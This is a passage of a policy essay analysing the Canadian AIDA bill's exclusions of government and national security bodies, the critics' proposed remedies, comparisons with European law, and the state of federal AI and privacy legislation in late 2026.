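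Other critics also objected to the institutional exclusion. OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023), signed by 19 organisations and 26 individuals, argued that the government should have planned rules for the public and private sectors at once. Sam Andrey of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, told the committee that AIDA created a "double standard" because it would regulate the companies that develop facial recognition for police but not the public servants who operate it.

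Catherine Gribbin, another witness, had a narrower concern about war. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, she said people might take AIDA's silence to mean that no law governs military AI, when international humanitarian law already does. She wanted this stated in the bill. The change would have clarified the exempt bodies' existing duties without adding new ones.

### The government's reasons

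In Annex B, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada relied on the Charter, the Directive and the suppliers' duties. It also argued that federal institutions operate in a different context from companies.

The Charter places obligations on government that companies don't have. But it mostly helps people after something has gone wrong, and only if they find out about the system and can challenge it. It doesn't specifically require departments to test software before using it or to publish a description of it. The Charter also binds police officers, but the government evidently did not think that was enough, since Annex B says that policing tools must be assessed for bias and their potential impacts rigorously analysed.

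The Directive is a better answer because it does require testing and publication, but the government has since described its limits. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) states that the Directive "is not law" and covers about 100 departments, while the Privacy Act covers more than 250 institutions. It adds that existing rights to see and correct personal data may not fully address the risks of automated decisions, and that no federal legislation fills this gap. The Secretariat runs the Directive, so it had little reason to understate its effect.

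The argument about context justifies writing different rules for government, as Parliament did for privacy, but it doesn't justify leaving government without a statute. Duties tied to trade fit a benefits office badly, and it makes little sense for one department to fine another.

The supplier argument is the government's best defence of the institutional exclusion, because departments buy much of the AI they use. But it doesn't apply to software that departments write themselves or to how they use what they buy. It also doesn't justify the security exclusion, which removed the suppliers' duties too.

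Annex B contains no defence of subsection 3(2), but one could be based on secrecy. The amendments would have let the Commissioner enter a company's premises, copy its data and test its systems, which might expose intelligence methods. A public description of a surveillance tool might also help the people it targets.

That would justify limits on who inspects the product and what they publish, but it wouldn't explain why a supplier should not have to test the product for bias. ICLMG's proposed Commissioner could have required staff to hold security clearances and could have reported secret matters to the minister confidentially. Any confidential report on national security would also have gone to NSIRA and the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians.

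### What each remedy would have changed

The critics' proposals differed most in whether they reached the agencies' suppliers, the government itself, or both. The table assumes the November 2023 amendments.

| Remedy | A company supplying CSIS | A department using software it wrote itself |
|---|---|---|
| Strike subsection 3(2) | Duties, if the use fell in a high-impact class | No change |
| Reverse subsection 3(2) and add a security class | Duties, with the use clearly high-impact | No change |
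| Strike subsection 3(1) as well | Same as striking 3(2) alone | Few new duties unless the trade limit also went |
| Write a new law for both sectors | Duties under the new law | Duties under the new law |
| Match procurement rules to AIDA | Contract terms, if the rules covered CSIS | No change |
| Withdraw AIDA | No AIDA duties | No AIDA duties |

ICLMG asked the committee to remove AIDA from the bill or, failing that, to strike the security exclusion in subsection 3(2). Even without that subsection, CSIS, CSE and the defence department would have been exempt as federal institutions. The government's list of high-impact classes covered hiring, biometrics and policing but had no class for intelligence work, so a company that sold CSIS a tool for sorting intercepted messages might have had few duties even if the exclusion were removed.

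*AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024), which ICLMG and OpenMedia also backed, addressed this problem by proposing to reverse subsection 3(2), so that AIDA would expressly apply to "commercially-acquired" products under the same officials' direction or control. Cabinet's power to add officials would then have widened the Act's reach instead of narrowing it. The package would also have added an eighth high-impact class, for AI that helps CSE and CSIS employees or members of the Armed Forces do their jobs. It would not have covered the defence department's civilian staff, and software that an agency wrote for itself would have stayed exempt.

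Deleting subsection 3(1) would not have been enough to cover government institutions, because Part 1's trade limit would still have left most departments without duties. The Act would also have needed a different regulator because, as Andrey pointed out, an official of the industry department was badly placed to oversee AI across the whole public sector. He admitted that this "would not be an easy amendment job".

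ICLMG doubted that the committee could extend AIDA to government institutions or create an adequate, independent oversight body. After second reading, the House has already approved a bill's principle, and committee amendments must stay within the bill's scope. ICLMG expected both changes to be ruled outside that scope. This was one of its main reasons for wanting the government to withdraw AIDA and start again, though it also proposed an independent Commissioner in case AIDA went ahead.

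According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 102* (2023), Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill University, and her colleague Renee Sieber proposed replacing the Act with a broader law covering the public and private sectors. They wanted several departments to write it, outside the industry department. Brandusescu argued that a department that promotes an industry will end up favouring it when regulating it. Her version would have held security and police agencies accountable, along with companies such as Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments.

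Brandusescu's proposal would have covered the most of all these proposals, but it was the least worked out. She told the committee that several agencies should share the work, but did not say how they would inspect a secret system. At the same hearing Bianca Wylie, a partner at Digital Public, opposed any new AI regulator and wanted ministers to handle AI within their existing sectors. That might work for cars or forestry, but it would put the defence minister in charge of regulating the minister's own department.

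Ashley Casovan, who led the first version of the Directive at the Treasury Board Secretariat, suggested a smaller change. In remarks reproduced by openparliament.ca, she said that most departments buy their AI systems, so the government's procurement rules should match AIDA. The government could do much of this without legislation by writing the supplier's duties into its contracts. Contracts could also bind a company that AIDA would not have covered because it sold only within its own province.

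The weakness is enforcement, because the department would have to hold its supplier to the contract and might prefer not to if it needed the software urgently. The rules also wouldn't cover software a department wrote itself. They would cover security agencies' purchases only if the government didn't exempt them.

Many critics wanted AIDA withdrawn altogether. The OpenMedia letter argued that a better law could still take effect in 2025, the government's target. The minister warned in his letter to the committee that failing to act would leave AI systems unregulated "for many more years". Casovan had also joined 75 other researchers in signing an April 2023 letter that urged Parliament to proceed.

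The minister has turned out to be right about the delay, since the government's June 2026 privacy bill did not replace AIDA. But the public sector lost less than the private sector when AIDA died, because AIDA would have put no duties on federal institutions. The public sector mainly lost the testing and documentation that suppliers would have had to do before selling to bodies such as the police and courts.

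### How European law handles the same problem

Several critics cited the European Union as a model. The comparison supports their case on government institutions, because the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers public authorities that develop or use AI as well as companies. It helps them less on security, because the EU law also has a security exclusion.

Article 2(3) of the EU law excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public or private body uses them. Like the Directive's exclusion and unlike AIDA's, this exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it probably would not cover an intelligence agency's payroll software. If a company sells the same tool to an army and a police force, the EU law can still apply to the police version.

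The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also adopted an AI convention in 2024. Canada followed the drafting as an observer state, as the OpenMedia letter noted. The convention covers public authorities, but it leaves out national defence and does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. AIDA had no such condition, although Canada's other legal obligations would still have applied.

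Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, objected to similar exclusions in March 2023. In passages that ICLMG quotes, she criticised an "entrenched practice" of exempting military and security AI from ordinary oversight. She wanted the EU law to cover AI developed for military or dual use, and the convention to cover national defence. She wrote that if the convention left out defence, it would be irrelevant to the region's most serious human rights concerns.

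The final texts did not adopt her position. That doesn't make her wrong, but it means Canada was not unusual in having a security exclusion. AIDA's exclusion was broader in that it covered even an agency's routine software and let cabinet add officials with no security role.

### Where the demand stands in late 2026

Prime Minister Mark Carney released a new national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. It promises new legislation, investments and programs over five years (Schmitz, *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming*, 2026). It includes more than C$2 billion to expand AI use in the public and private sectors and improve AI literacy (Global Government Forum, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, 2026). Government use of AI could therefore grow considerably before Parliament passes any law about it.

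The law firm Baker McKenzie writes in *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* that the strategy helps fill the void AIDA left. It may do so as a statement of plans, but a strategy imposes no legal duties.

The law firm Gowling WLG notes that Bill C-36, the private-sector privacy bill that followed eleven days later, has provisions on automated decision-making but no separate AI statute. The bill applies to organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activities, according to Blaney McMurtry's *Bill C-36* (2026). It could therefore cover a company that supplies AI to the government, but not a department deciding benefit claims.

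C-36 would also separate the public and private sectors further. The Privacy Commissioner now oversees both, but the bill would move oversight of the private sector to a new commission and leave the Commissioner with only the Privacy Act, as Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* explains.

The main proposal for the public sector comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's review of the Privacy Act. It would put the Directive's transparency requirements into law for every institution the Privacy Act covers. These are the same institutions that AIDA excluded by using the Privacy Act's definition of a government institution.

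A federal institution would have to notify people when it used an automated system. If they asked, it would have to explain how the system supported a decision about them and what personal data it used. They could also ask for a human to review the decision if they believed the system had made a mistake.

The proposal would cover Crown corporations and other bodies outside the Directive, and in principle CSIS and CSE. It has no equivalent of AIDA's duties on suppliers, and it doesn't turn the Directive's bias testing requirements into law. It also applies only where a system uses personal data to make or support a decision that directly affects someone. That limit alone would probably exclude much intelligence analysis.

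A companion proposal would make privacy impact assessments a legal requirement. Government policy already requires them when institutions use personal data to make decisions about people. Institutions might also have to publish summaries, but could leave out anything that might harm national security. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) wants the law to require assessments for high-impact AI systems and for training AI models on personal information too, which could cover some systems that are never used to make decisions about people.

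The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, is also concerned about enforcement. Under the government's proposal, he could make an institution that broke the law write and publish a plan to correct the problem, but the institution would choose what the plan contained. If it failed to carry out the plan, the matter could go to court. Dufresne wrote that the proposal risked "replacing one non-binding mechanism with another", and asked for the power to order institutions to comply.

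The consultation closed on 10 July 2026, and the Government of Canada (2026) plans to publish its findings in the winter of 2026–27.
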